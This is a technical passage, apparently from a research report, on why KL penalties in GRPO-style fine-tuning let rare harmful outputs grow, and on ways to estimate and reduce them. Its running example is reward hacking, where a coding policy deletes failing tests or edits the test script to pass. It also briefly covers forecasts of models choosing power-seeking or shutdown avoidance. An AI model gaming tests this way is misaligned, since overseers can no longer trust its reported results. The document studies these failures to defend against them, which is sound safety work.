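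Honest solutions limit deletion here just as they do under the reverse KL, because the closed form multiplies all outputs with the same reward by the same factor. If the reference solves the problem honestly half the time, the probability of deletion is at most two in a billion. If it does so once in a million attempts, that probability can reach one in a thousand. The 90% figure applies to problems that the reference has no realistic chance of solving.

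### Comparison with GRPO's advantages

GRPO divides each group's reward differences by their standard deviation, which makes the comparison with β much more lopsided. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, write out the weight that GRPO gives to a sampled token. In the notation used here it is

A · (π/π_old) − β · (1 − r)

where π_old is the policy that wrote the token, and clipping can set the first term to zero. If a share s of the group succeeds, each success has an advantage of √((1 − s)/s). A lone success in a group of G completions therefore gets √(G − 1), which is 2.6 for 8 completions, 3.9 for 16 and 7.9 for 64.

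The penalty on a token that has become more likely is at most β. With DeepSeekMath's settings (64 completions and a β of 0.04), the advantage of a lone success is about 200 times the largest possible penalty. With R1-Zero's settings (16 completions and a β of 0.001), it is nearly 4,000 times as large. A reverse-KL coefficient would not cancel the advantage either. At R1-Zero's β, that would take a log-ratio of 3,900, and an output that goes from one in a billion to certainty has a log-ratio of 20.7.

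Averaging over many groups doesn't make the penalty effective. A rare output that is the only one to earn a reward receives an average upward push of ε · √(G − 1), so the threshold moves from A = β to √(G − 1) = β. Normalisation removes the effect of the reward's size. If deleting the tests earned 0.51 and every other program earned 0.50, a lone deletion in a group of 16 completions would still get an advantage of 3.9. With that group size and a β of 0.04, the output's probability settles at about 99% instead of 96%.

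Clipping slows this growth more than the penalty does, but it doesn't change the probability the output eventually reaches. With a typical limit of 1.2, the reward stops raising a token's probability once it has risen by about 20% since sampling. Going from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 then takes at least about 25 batches that contain the output, although a single large step can overshoot the limit.

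The reward doesn't always favour the harmful output. If a lone deletion fails and the other 15 programs pass, its advantage is −3.9, and the reward suppresses it far more strongly than any KL term. If all 16 completions earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and only the KL penalty changes the policy. This is likely for harms the scoring procedure doesn't measure, such as slanted advice accompanying a correct answer. k3 in the loss pushes such an output back towards its reference probability, but at a log-ratio of 9.2 it pushes about a ninth as hard as the reverse KL, and only when the trainer samples the output.

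The need for sampling is also the best objection to the 90% figure, because GRPO can't directly reinforce an output that is never sampled. A run as long as R1-Zero's has about a 0.5% chance of ever sampling an output with a probability of one in a billion. Zhou and colleagues point out that completions of one prompt tend to fail in similar ways, so the real chance of discovering a rare success is lower than the usual formula implies. The output first has to become more common through generalisation from other rewarded behaviour. If its probability rises to one in 100,000, a run of the same length would sample it about 53 times. The penalty can act on the output only once it is sampled, and its coefficient is then 0.001 against an advantage of up to 3.9.

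### Outputs that need several unlikely tokens

Tang and Munos's closed form is for a single choice, but a completion is a sequence of choices. The threshold also applies to sequences, in a slightly different form. Suppose a harmful completion needs n particular tokens, each almost impossible under the reference, and earns a reward of 1 only if all of them appear. Every other completion earns 0, all completions have the same length, and the trainer uses plain rewards without dividing by the standard deviation.

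Let V be the average reward once the policy has written a given one of these tokens. By the same calculation as before, the probability of that token settles at 1 − β/V. The average reward just before it is then V · (1 − β/V), or V − β. Each unlikely token therefore takes β off the value of the plan, and the whole completion settles at a probability of

1 − n · β

At β = 0.1 this gives 90% for one token, 80% for two, and 0% for ten. A harm would need 25 such tokens at β = 0.04, or 1,000 at 0.001, for the penalty to cancel its gain in reward. Few harms involve that many. For example, once an agent has typed the start of a command that deletes a directory, the reference model would probably finish the command the same way, so only the first few tokens count towards n.

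The penalty can delay a harmful output several tokens long even when it can't prevent it. Early in training, writing the first token seldom leads to a reward, because the later tokens are still improbable. V is then below β, and the first token stays near its reference probability. V rises above β only after the policy has sampled the whole sequence often enough to make the later tokens likely.

### Clamping removes the gradient

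Many implementations clamp the log-ratio to a fixed range before computing k3, so that the exponential can't overflow. Automatic differentiation gives the clamped log-ratio a gradient of zero outside that range, so the penalty doesn't pull back the tokens whose probabilities have moved furthest from the reference.

Jung saw this happen in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that does most of its reasoning in hidden states instead of text. The clearest warning before a collapse was a small number of tokens whose log-ratios had passed the limit. With nothing to pull them back, they drifted further and eventually caused the rest of the policy to drift too. Jung reports no run that isolates the clamp, so this is an observation from training and not a controlled result, but the mechanism follows directly from how clamping works.

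In July 2026, verl's source code applied two clamps to k3. It limited the log-ratio to between −20 and 20, and then limited the estimate to 10. The second limit takes effect at log-ratios much closer to zero. k3 reaches 10 when the log-ratio is about 11, meaning a token is 60,000 times as likely as under the reference, or about −2.6, meaning it is only 14 times less likely.

For acquired outputs, the clamp removes a coefficient that was never larger than 1. It removes more for tokens that the policy is abandoning, which k3 is best at pulling back. In the refusal example, where "Sorry" has fallen from 0.5 to 0.001, the clamp reduces the average pull on its raw score from 0.499 to 0.0005. The reverse KL would give 0.007. The clamp also lowers the long-run average of the logged value from 0.685 to 0.202 nats, because "Sorry" now counts as 10 instead of 493. Comparing logged k1 and k3 to find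 missing mass therefore doesn't work with these clamped values.

The same code can avoid clamping the gradient with `k3+`, the hybrid described earlier, which uses the k2 gradient and clamps only the reported value. The k1 option isn't clamped either, so the usual penalty in the reward is unaffected. The `full` option, which the documentation describes as an exact sum over the vocabulary, raises an error in this function.

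An April 2026 copy of *grpo_trainer.py*, from Hugging Face's TRL library, computed k3 without a clamp. Its `use_bias_correction_kl` option, which applies DeepSeek's repair, works only if the trainer calculates the importance ratio separately for each token. TRL can also use one ratio for the whole completion, based on the average over its tokens, and the correction then almost disappears. For a decisive token with a log-ratio of 10 in a 4,000-token completion, differentiating the code's formula gives a coefficient of 1.002 instead of 10. Hugging Face's recipe for GSPO, a GRPO variant, uses whole-completion ratios but sets β to zero, so the problem arises there only if somebody switches the penalty back on.

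Jung's fix replaces the clamp with a straight line. Within limits of ±5, the penalty follows the ordinary formula. Outside them, it continues at the slope it had at the limit, so a token that has drifted still gets a constant pull. The Huber loss in statistics uses the same idea to limit the influence of outliers without ignoring them.

The repair's effect depends on the sign, because the paper inverts the ratio in k3. The next table gives the coefficient at four log-ratios.

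| Penalty in the loss | 4 | 12 | −2 | −6.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k2, or k3 with an attached per-token ratio | 4 | 12 | −2 | −6.2 |
| Plain k3 | 0.98 | 1.00 | −6.4 | −492 |
| k3 with the estimate clamped at 10 | 0.98 | 0 | −6.4 | 0 |
| Straight-line repair, ratio the right way round | 0.98 | 0.99 | −6.4 | −147 |
| Straight-line repair, as printed | 54 | 147 | −0.86 | −0.99 |

With the ratio corrected, the repair gives an acquired output a coefficient of 0.99, so it is no better than plain k3 at discouraging that output. The printed version would discourage it strongly. Jung used a peak β of 0.005 and groups of 32 completions, and did not divide by the standard deviation, so the only successful completion in a group had an advantage of 0.97. The printed penalty would subtract up to 0.74 from that advantage, while the corrected penalty would subtract 0.005.

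The inverted formula is a reasonable penalty against acquired outputs, even though it is a mistake as an estimate of the KL. When used in the loss without the straight line, its gradient is that of half the chi-squared divergence. The best policy under that penalty raises an output's probability in proportion to its reward instead of exponentially. With β at 0.1 and the usual reward advantage of 1, the probability of deletion would rise from 1 in a billion to 11 in a billion, whereas the forward KL allows 90%. The drawback is noise, because a sampled deletion with a log-ratio of 9.2 would have a coefficient of 10,000. A single one could ruin an update, so the slope needs some bound.

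PyTorch documents an optional setting for its reinforcement-learning library, `kl_mask_threshold`, that drops a token from the loss when ½(ln r)² exceeds a chosen value. A threshold of 10 would drop tokens with a log-ratio beyond about 4.5 in either direction. Unlike clamping the KL term, this also stops the reward from pushing the token's log-ratio further. The reward can still reinforce the other tokens in the completion, including the steps that led up to the harmful one.

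A short test shows what a trainer's own function does at the four log-ratios in the table:

```python
import torch

log_ratio = torch.tensor([4.0, 12.0, -2.0, -6.2])
ref = torch.full((4,), -20.0)
logp = (ref + log_ratio).requires_grad_()

d = ref - logp
k = d.exp() - 1 - d              # put the trainer's own estimate here

k.sum().backward()
print(logp.grad)                 # plain k3: 0.98, 1.00, -6.4, -492
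```

If the second and fourth values are zero, the function clamps. Clamps change between releases, so the test should run on the installed version of whichever library is used, whether it is one of these two, OpenRLHF or another.

### What the forward KL protects

k3 in the loss is good at stopping the policy from abandoning what the reference does. Zhou and colleagues describe the KL term in GRPO as acting mainly as a floor under probabilities that training has reduced. The closed form gives the height of that floor. λ can't exceed the highest reward by more than β, because otherwise every output would fall below its reference probability and the total would be less than 1. So an output whose reward is D below the highest keeps at least this fraction of its reference probability:

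β / (β + D)

Suppose the reference model refuses a dangerous request half the time, and a faulty reward gives 1 for complying and 0 for refusing. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy refuses 4.8% of the time under the forward KL and about once in 22,000 attempts under the reverse KL.

The same floor also limits how much training can reduce harmful outputs the model inherited. If the reward is 1 lower for the toxic cleaning advice than for other answers, training can make the advice 22,000 times rarer under the reverse KL, but only 11 times rarer under the forward KL, from one in 10 million to one in 110 million.

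Clamping the penalty can remove the floor. verl's clamp removes the penalty's gradient once the policy's probability falls below a fourteenth of the reference probability. At β = 0.1 the floor is an eleventh of the reference probability, so the clamp leaves it in place. At β = 0.04 the floor is a twenty-sixth, so the gradient disappears before the policy reaches it, and the penalty no longer stops the refusals from vanishing.

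### How much has been tested on language models

Tang and Munos's convergence test supports the closed form, but even the rarest of its 100 outcomes, typically with a probability of about one in 2,000 under the reference, was too common to show the threshold clearly. Their MATH runs measured average reward and average KL, and either could stay the same while a rare output became thousands of times as likely.

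Their distillation experiment is closer. The small model often wrote tokens to which the large model gave very low probability, and training with k3 in the loss made little progress. A coefficient capped at 1 on those tokens could explain this, though Tang and Munos give only the general explanation that the two gradients differ when the models are far apart.

Zhou and colleagues tracked GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model for 240 steps and found that its confidence rose towards 100% on wrong answers as well as right ones. They attribute this to clipping, which stops pushing a token's probability down sooner than it stops pushing it up. The result would also fit a penalty that does little to resist rising probabilities, and their experiment doesn't separate the two causes. The stability of k3 in Shah and colleagues' runs isn't evidence about rare outputs either, because training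 can be stable while the model settles on a harmful shortcut.

None of these experiments rewarded something that the reference almost never writes. A developer could test this directly with little compute. They could pick a harmless token that a small model writes first in about one of every 10,000 completions, give completions that start with it a reward of 1 and all others 0, and train with plain rewards and a β of 0.2. The token should come to start about 80% of completions with k3 in the loss, but only about 1.5% with k2 in the loss.

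## Measuring and reducing rare harmful outputs by other means

A training run computes log-probabilities only for text the policy samples, but they can be computed for any text. An auditor who already has a harmful completion, perhaps from an old incident or another model, can compute its log-probability under both the policy and the reference. This takes one forward pass through each model and no sampling, so it needs the least compute of any test for a rare output.

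### Scoring known harmful completions

Suppose an auditor has a program that deletes the failing tests, and the program's log-probability is −99.2 under the reference and −90 under the policy. The log-ratio is 9.2, so training has made this program about ten thousand times more likely. The auditor can calculate this even if the training run never sampled a program that deletes tests.

The log-probabilities don't show how often the policy deletes tests. e^(−90), about 10^(−39), is the probability of one exact text, and many other programs also delete the tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem when it uses the probability of a single sentence to measure whether a model explains how to make a dangerous chemical, because that probability doesn't count the same instructions with the ingredients in a different order.

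Scoring a shorter text covers more cases, because the probability of a prefix is the total probability of all completions that begin with it. If dangerous answers to a request nearly always begin with "Sure", the probability of that one token covers nearly all of them. For a coding agent, the auditor can take a realistic transcript up to the decision and score only the command that deletes the tests. This also works for inherited outputs, since it measures the probability itself, not just a change in it. Jones and colleagues similarly measured the probability of a key word, given the question and the answer up to that word. These probabilities are larger, but they apply to an attacker who can write the beginning of the model's answer.

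A collection of harmful completions can also show how much a whole class has changed. Let H be the class, with total probability p under the policy and q under the reference. If the completions are a random sample of the reference's own harmful outputs, the average of π/π_ref over them is

Σ_{y∈H} [π_ref(y)/q] · [π(y)/π_ref(y)] = p/q

A collection written by hand isn't such a sample, so its average ratio is only a rough guide. It also leaves out harmful completions that nobody has written down. For example, if the policy has learned to edit the script that runs the tests, every known deletion program could still have a log-ratio of zero.

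### Estimating the probability of a rare token

Low-probability estimation tries to measure how often a model does something without relying on it to turn up in random samples. In the random-input test described earlier, Wu and Hilton compared methods for estimating how often a particular token is the model's top-scoring next token. They gave each method 65,536 runs of the model. With that many runs, plain sampling would usually return zero for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or Spanish word fragments, with every token drawn independently.

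Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare output common, and corrects for the change. Suppose one input in a million triggers the output, and the new distribution makes such inputs a hundred thousand times as common. One run in ten then produces the output. Each of those runs counts as 0.00001 instead of 1, so the average is still one in a million.

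Both methods use the model's gradients to find input tokens that raise the target token's score. One chooses the token at each position independently. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can find tokens that raise the score only in combination. The independent method did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones, where Wu and Hilton think interactions between tokens matter more.

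The other approach, activation extrapolation, runs the model on ordinary inputs, records the activations just before the output layer, and extrapolates to unobserved values, without searching for a triggering input. The better version, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 runs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations, enough to register an event of probability 10⁻⁹. But the calculation assumes the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

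Both importance-sampling methods beat QLD. Wu and Hilton still think activation methods are worth developing, because importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that triggers the output. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input that produces a given hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the model's output as random.

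The ranking also depends on how one scores the estimates. Wu and Hilton's score has the same formula as k3, r − 1 − ln r, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. It penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. Because the score is infinite for an estimate of zero, they first fitted a correction to each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real audit wouldn't have.

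Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replace this score with one that stays finite at zero. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, it is

p^(α−2) · ∫ from p to p̂ of (t − p) · (t + s)^(−α) dt

The small shift s keeps the integral finite, and α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. When s is zero, setting α to 2 gives Wu and Hilton's score, and setting it to 1.5 treats both errors equally.

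They also apply adaptive multilevel splitting, an existing technique that reaches a rare event through a series of easier steps, to a language model's activations:

1. Fit a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations that ordinary inputs produce just before the output layer.
2. Draw a population of artificial activations from it. Score each by how far the target token's raw score is above or below the best competitor's.
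3. Set a threshold that part of the population passes, discard the rest, and replace them with copies of the survivors.
4. Move the copies around at random without letting any fall below the threshold, then raise the threshold and repeat until the target token wins.

The estimate is the product of the shares that passed each threshold. If half the population passes each time, estimating the probability of a 10⁻⁹ event takes about 30 rounds.

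Parulekar and Liu tested this on the same models and range of probabilities. The table compares splitting with QLD. The middle columns show the score for an estimate wrong by a factor of ten, ignoring the shift.

| Scoring rule | Ten times too low | Ten times too high | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error in powers of ten | 1 | 1 | splitting better at all three model sizes |
| New score, α = 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 | splitting better with 1 and 4 layers, tied with 2 |
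| New score, α = 2 | 6.70 | 1.40 | QLD better |

QLD does best in the last row because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. An auditor who mainly fears missing a harm might prefer that bias. The importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and Wu and Hilton's correction had partly hidden these zeros.

None of these estimates is precise. The spread of errors across tokens was 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten, depending on the method. The true values are uncertain at the bottom of the range, because four expected hits in 4.3 billion runs leave a relative standard error of about 48%. Splitting can also find activations that no real text would produce.

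The larger obstacle for an auditor is that all of these results concern single tokens, chosen without randomness by transformers of one to four layers. Harmful behavior such as deleting tests or slanting medical advice takes many tokens. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer worried about one particular token could filter it out.

### Estimating the probability of a harmful completion

Importance sampling also works on whole completions if the auditor fixes the prompt and changes the model that answers it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, called the proposal. For k completions from it, the estimate is

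p ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ [π(yᵢ)/proposal(yᵢ)] · h(yᵢ)

where h is 1 if a judge (another model) classifies the completion as harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose 20 of 500 completions are harmful, and each is e⁶, or about 400, times as likely under the proposal as under the policy. Each hit then counts as 0.0025, and the estimate is one in 10,000. With 500 ordinary samples, the auditor would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful completion.

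Angell and colleagues build the proposal with activation steering. They subtract the model's average internal activations on safe examples from those on unsafe ones, and add a multiple of the difference to its activations as it writes. A strongly steered model writes text that the original would hardly ever write, which makes the importance weights very uneven. They therefore mix the steered model's next-token probabilities with the original's, and can switch back to the original after a number of tokens. After the switch, the proposal's probabilities equal the original's, so the rest of the completion doesn't change the weight. They choose the settings using a tenth of the prompts.

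The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer completions. The comparison used 10,000 ordinary completions for each of 313 harmful requests, none of which contained a jailbreak. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One answer, always the top token | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
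| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is sensitive to the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The differences between models suggest that judge errors don't fully explain the results, but anyone measuring such small probabilities should read the flagged completions.

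An auditor could use the same proposal samples to distinguish harmful outputs the model acquired in training from those it inherited from the reference. Replacing π with π_ref in the formula estimates the reference's probability of the same harm without generating new samples. The main risk is that the proposal never produces the harm, which then adds nothing to the estimate. For example, steering a model away from refusals won't necessarily make it delete tests. Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one wording is weak evidence about another.

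### Forecasting from a small set of prompts

Jones and colleagues address this variation by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the prompt produces a given behaviour. They use the largest elicitation probabilities in a small test set to forecast the largest one in a large deployment.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme-value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample, suggests that for large n the quantity −ln(−ln Q(n)) often rises in a straight line with ln n. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest values in the test set and extend it. For example, suppose Q is one in a million at n = 100 and one in 10,000 at n = 1,000. Then −ln Q has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third for every tenfold increase in prompts, the forecasts are:

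| Prompts, n | −ln Q(n) | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |

They tested this on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, using several Claude models and 100,000 generated prompts per substance. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 later prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. With 900 test prompts and 90,000 later ones, this rose to 86%. Some of the misses must have been very large, because the average error was still 1.7 powers of ten. A simpler method, which fitted a normal curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Its forecasts were too low in 72%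 of cases, compared with 34% for the line.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which has the weakness described earlier. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained a key word. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, though the probabilities were larger than in the other tests. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

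Another test covered behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself, under different instructions from a supposed developer. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. A model's choice between two given options may be a poor guide to what it would do unprompted as an agent.

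The total risk can be high even when the forecast for the worst prompt is low. If each of 10,000 prompts has a one in 10,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk separately, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they had 1,000 test prompts.

Their tests extrapolate across at most three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 prompts to the 4 billion daily messages used earlier would take more than six, and the linear trend might not hold that far. The method also assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test set. Users who share a successful jailbreak would violate that assumption within hours.

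### Training against low-reward outputs

Finding rare harmful outputs is also the first step towards training them away. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* presents a method called RePULSe, which trains a second model to find bad outputs while the policy trains. The second model is again a proposal, and it aims at the distribution

σ(y) ∝ π(y) · exp(−b · R(y))

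This favours completions with low reward R, but also ones that the policy is relatively likely to write. With b at 5, a completion whose reward is 1 lower gets 148 times as much weight. Each training step has four parts:

1. Sample completions from the proposal and give each a weight proportional to σ(y) divided by the proposal's probability.
2. Update the proposal towards σ, using a loss that favours covering many kinds of bad output over finding one.
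3. Sample other completions from the policy and compute the usual reinforcement-learning update.
4. Add a term, with coefficient α, that lowers the policy's log-probability of the weighted completions from step 1, and update the policy.

Because σ changes with the policy, the proposal keeps targeting whatever bad outputs remain. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* also reports a failed version that applied ordinary reinforcement learning to the proposal's completions, with the average reward of those completions as the baseline. Since nearly all of them were bad, the update made the least bad ones more likely, and the policy soon learned to produce them.

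The experiments compared RePULSe with PPO, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm called REINFORCE, REINFORCE with an extra deduction for very low rewards, and a version of RePULSe that used the policy itself as the proposal. On average, this version has the same effect as changing the reward, so comparing the two shows how much the learned proposal adds. RePULSe received half as many policy updates as the other methods because it samples from two models.

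The mechanism shows most clearly in a small test where the language model DistilGPT2 completed the prompt "This man is a" with two tokens and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. There were few enough possible outputs to calculate the total probability of a swear word exactly. Standard training reduced this probability quickly at first, then hardly at all, because the policy had almost stopped sampling swear words. RePULSe continued to reduce it, to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

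The larger tests used 20,000 harmless and adversarial prompts:

| | SmolLM-135M | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Longest completion | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| KL coefficient | 0.2 | 2 |
| A completion counts as bad if its reward is below | −5 | −7 |
| Test completions per trained model | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Training runs per setting | 10 | 5 |

RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average return (the reward minus the KL penalty) and the frequency of bad outputs, especially where bad outputs were rarest. It also appeared to resist an attack that adds ten optimised tokens to a prompt, but the test covered only ten prompts.

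These results are for moderately rare outputs. A sample of 50,000 completions contains about five bad ones if the rate is one in 10,000, and usually none if it is one in a million. It is unknown whether the method still works at one in a billion. It may not, since the proposal has little to learn from if the starting model seldom writes bad outputs, as the paper notes.

The trade-off that a KL penalty forces between return and bad outputs appeared in the miniature test only at a KL coefficient of 10. At 0.1 or 1, the results were essentially the same as without a penalty. This fits the earlier calculation that the unavoidable loss from removing a rare output is small, about β · p. With a coefficient of 0.2 and bad outputs at one in 10,000, that loss is 0.00002, on a reward scale that runs from about −7 to 7. Most of the return lost in practice is therefore probably a side effect of pushing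 down completions that share weights with good ones. The paper found that α worked best between 0.1 and 0.2, and that higher values reduced the average return too much.

RePULSe also depends on the reward model giving harmful outputs a low score. It would work for the toxic cleaning advice if the reward model scores that advice low. It would not reduce test deletion that earns full marks, because σ would give programs that delete tests less weight than honest failures. A developer would need a separate measure of harm to aim the proposal at those programs. The proposal is a model trained to produce harmful outputs, so it needs protection from theft and misuse.

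### Penalising the ratio instead of its logarithm

The chi-squared divergence, χ², which came up earlier with the inverted k3 formula, can penalize rare acquired outputs more heavily than the reverse KL does, without anyone having to describe those outputs first. It grows with the ratio π/π_ref, while the reverse KL grows with the ratio's logarithm. Raising an output's probability from q to ε gives a χ² of (ε − q)²/[q · (1 − q)], or about ε²/q. If the probability of test deletion rises from one in 100 million to one in 10,000, the χ² is about 1, compared with a KL of 0.00082 nats. The difference is even larger for the extreme rewards behind catastrophic Goodhart. Raising the chance of exceeding a threshold from one in 10¹⁸ to one in 100,000 gives a KL of 0.0003 nats but a χ² of 100 million.

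Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, show why this helps when the reward is only a proxy for what the developer wants. Let c be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference, and measure both in standard deviations. For completions of a prompt, their bound is

true gain ≥ (1/c) · [proxy gain − √((1 − c²) · χ²)]

If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8, χ² is 1 and the proxy reward rises by 0.9, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375. No such bound holds for the KL, because the average error can be enormous even when the KL is tiny. Penalising χ² reportedly reduced reward hacking better than penalising the KL in four settings, one of them with a language model. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to preference data by replacing the ln(π/π_ref) in direct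 preference optimisation with π/π_ref + ln(π/π_ref).

A cap on the ratio is stricter still. If π/π_ref never exceeds C, no output or class of outputs can become more than C times as likely as under the reference. Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) describes an agent with this property. The agent ranks the reference's outputs by reward and samples from the reference, restricted to the top-ranked outputs that together make up 1/C of its probability.

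A fair comparison has to let each method learn the same amount, since a penalty that prevents all change would also prevent harm. In the table, the reference solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and each method is set so that the best policy solves it half the time. The other rows are for a different problem, where the reference deletes tests once in a billion attempts and every completion that doesn't delete tests earns 0.

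| Output | Reverse KL, β = 0.145 | χ², β = 0.001 | Ratio cap of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution, reward 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Deletion, reward 1 | 1 in a million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2 million |
| Deletion, reward 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 2 million |
| Deletion, reward 3 | 50% | 1.5 in a million | 1 in 2 million |

If deletion gets no more reward than an honest solution, the three methods are almost equally safe. The alternatives to KL are much better when a harmful output gets more reward than honest work, because the KL optimum multiplies an output's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, while the χ² factor grows only linearly. They are therefore most useful with reward models whose scores have no upper limit. χ² is also less sensitive to a badly chosen β, since halving β at most roughly doubles how much a rare output's probability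 can rise.

This protection weakens when the policy changes a lot for ordinary reasons. A policy with a given KL from the reference must have a χ² of at least e^KL − 1 and a largest ratio of at least e^KL. Amini and colleagues' film-review model, at 6.76 nats, would need a cap of at least 863, which still keeps a one-in-a-billion output below one in a million. The 4,000-token completions with small differences at every position averaged about 20 nats, so they would need a cap of at least 485 million, and the same output could then reach a probability of 49%. Capping each token's ratio instead avoids the need for such a large cap, but the ratios multiply across tokens. With a cap of 10 per token, a harmful output that needs four unlikely tokens can still become 10,000 times as likely.

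Neither a χ² penalty nor a check on the largest sampled ratio helps detect rare harmful outputs. The natural one-sample estimate of χ² is π/π_ref − 1, averaged over the policy's completions. In the test-deletion example, the true value is 1, but a batch of 1,024 completions contains no deletion 90% of the time and gives an estimate of −0.0001. A batch with one deletion gives 9.8. Getting within 10% of the true value takes about a million completions, as with k3. Training on this estimate gives half the χ² gradient on average, whether it goes in the reward or the loss, so placement matters less than for k1 or k3. But a deletion that isn't sampled still adds nothing to the gradient, and a check on the largest sampled ratio misses it too.

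A developer can enforce a cap without finding the harmful output by applying the cap when the model answers. One way is to draw k completions from the reference and return the one with the highest reward. A completion can be returned only if it is among the k draws, so its probability is at most k times its probability under the reference. With 16 draws, a deletion that has a one-in-a-billion chance under the reference has at most a 16-in-a-billion chance of being returned, however high its reward. The same limit applies to useful answers, so a solution that the reference finds once in 1,000 attempts would be returned at most 1.6% of the time.
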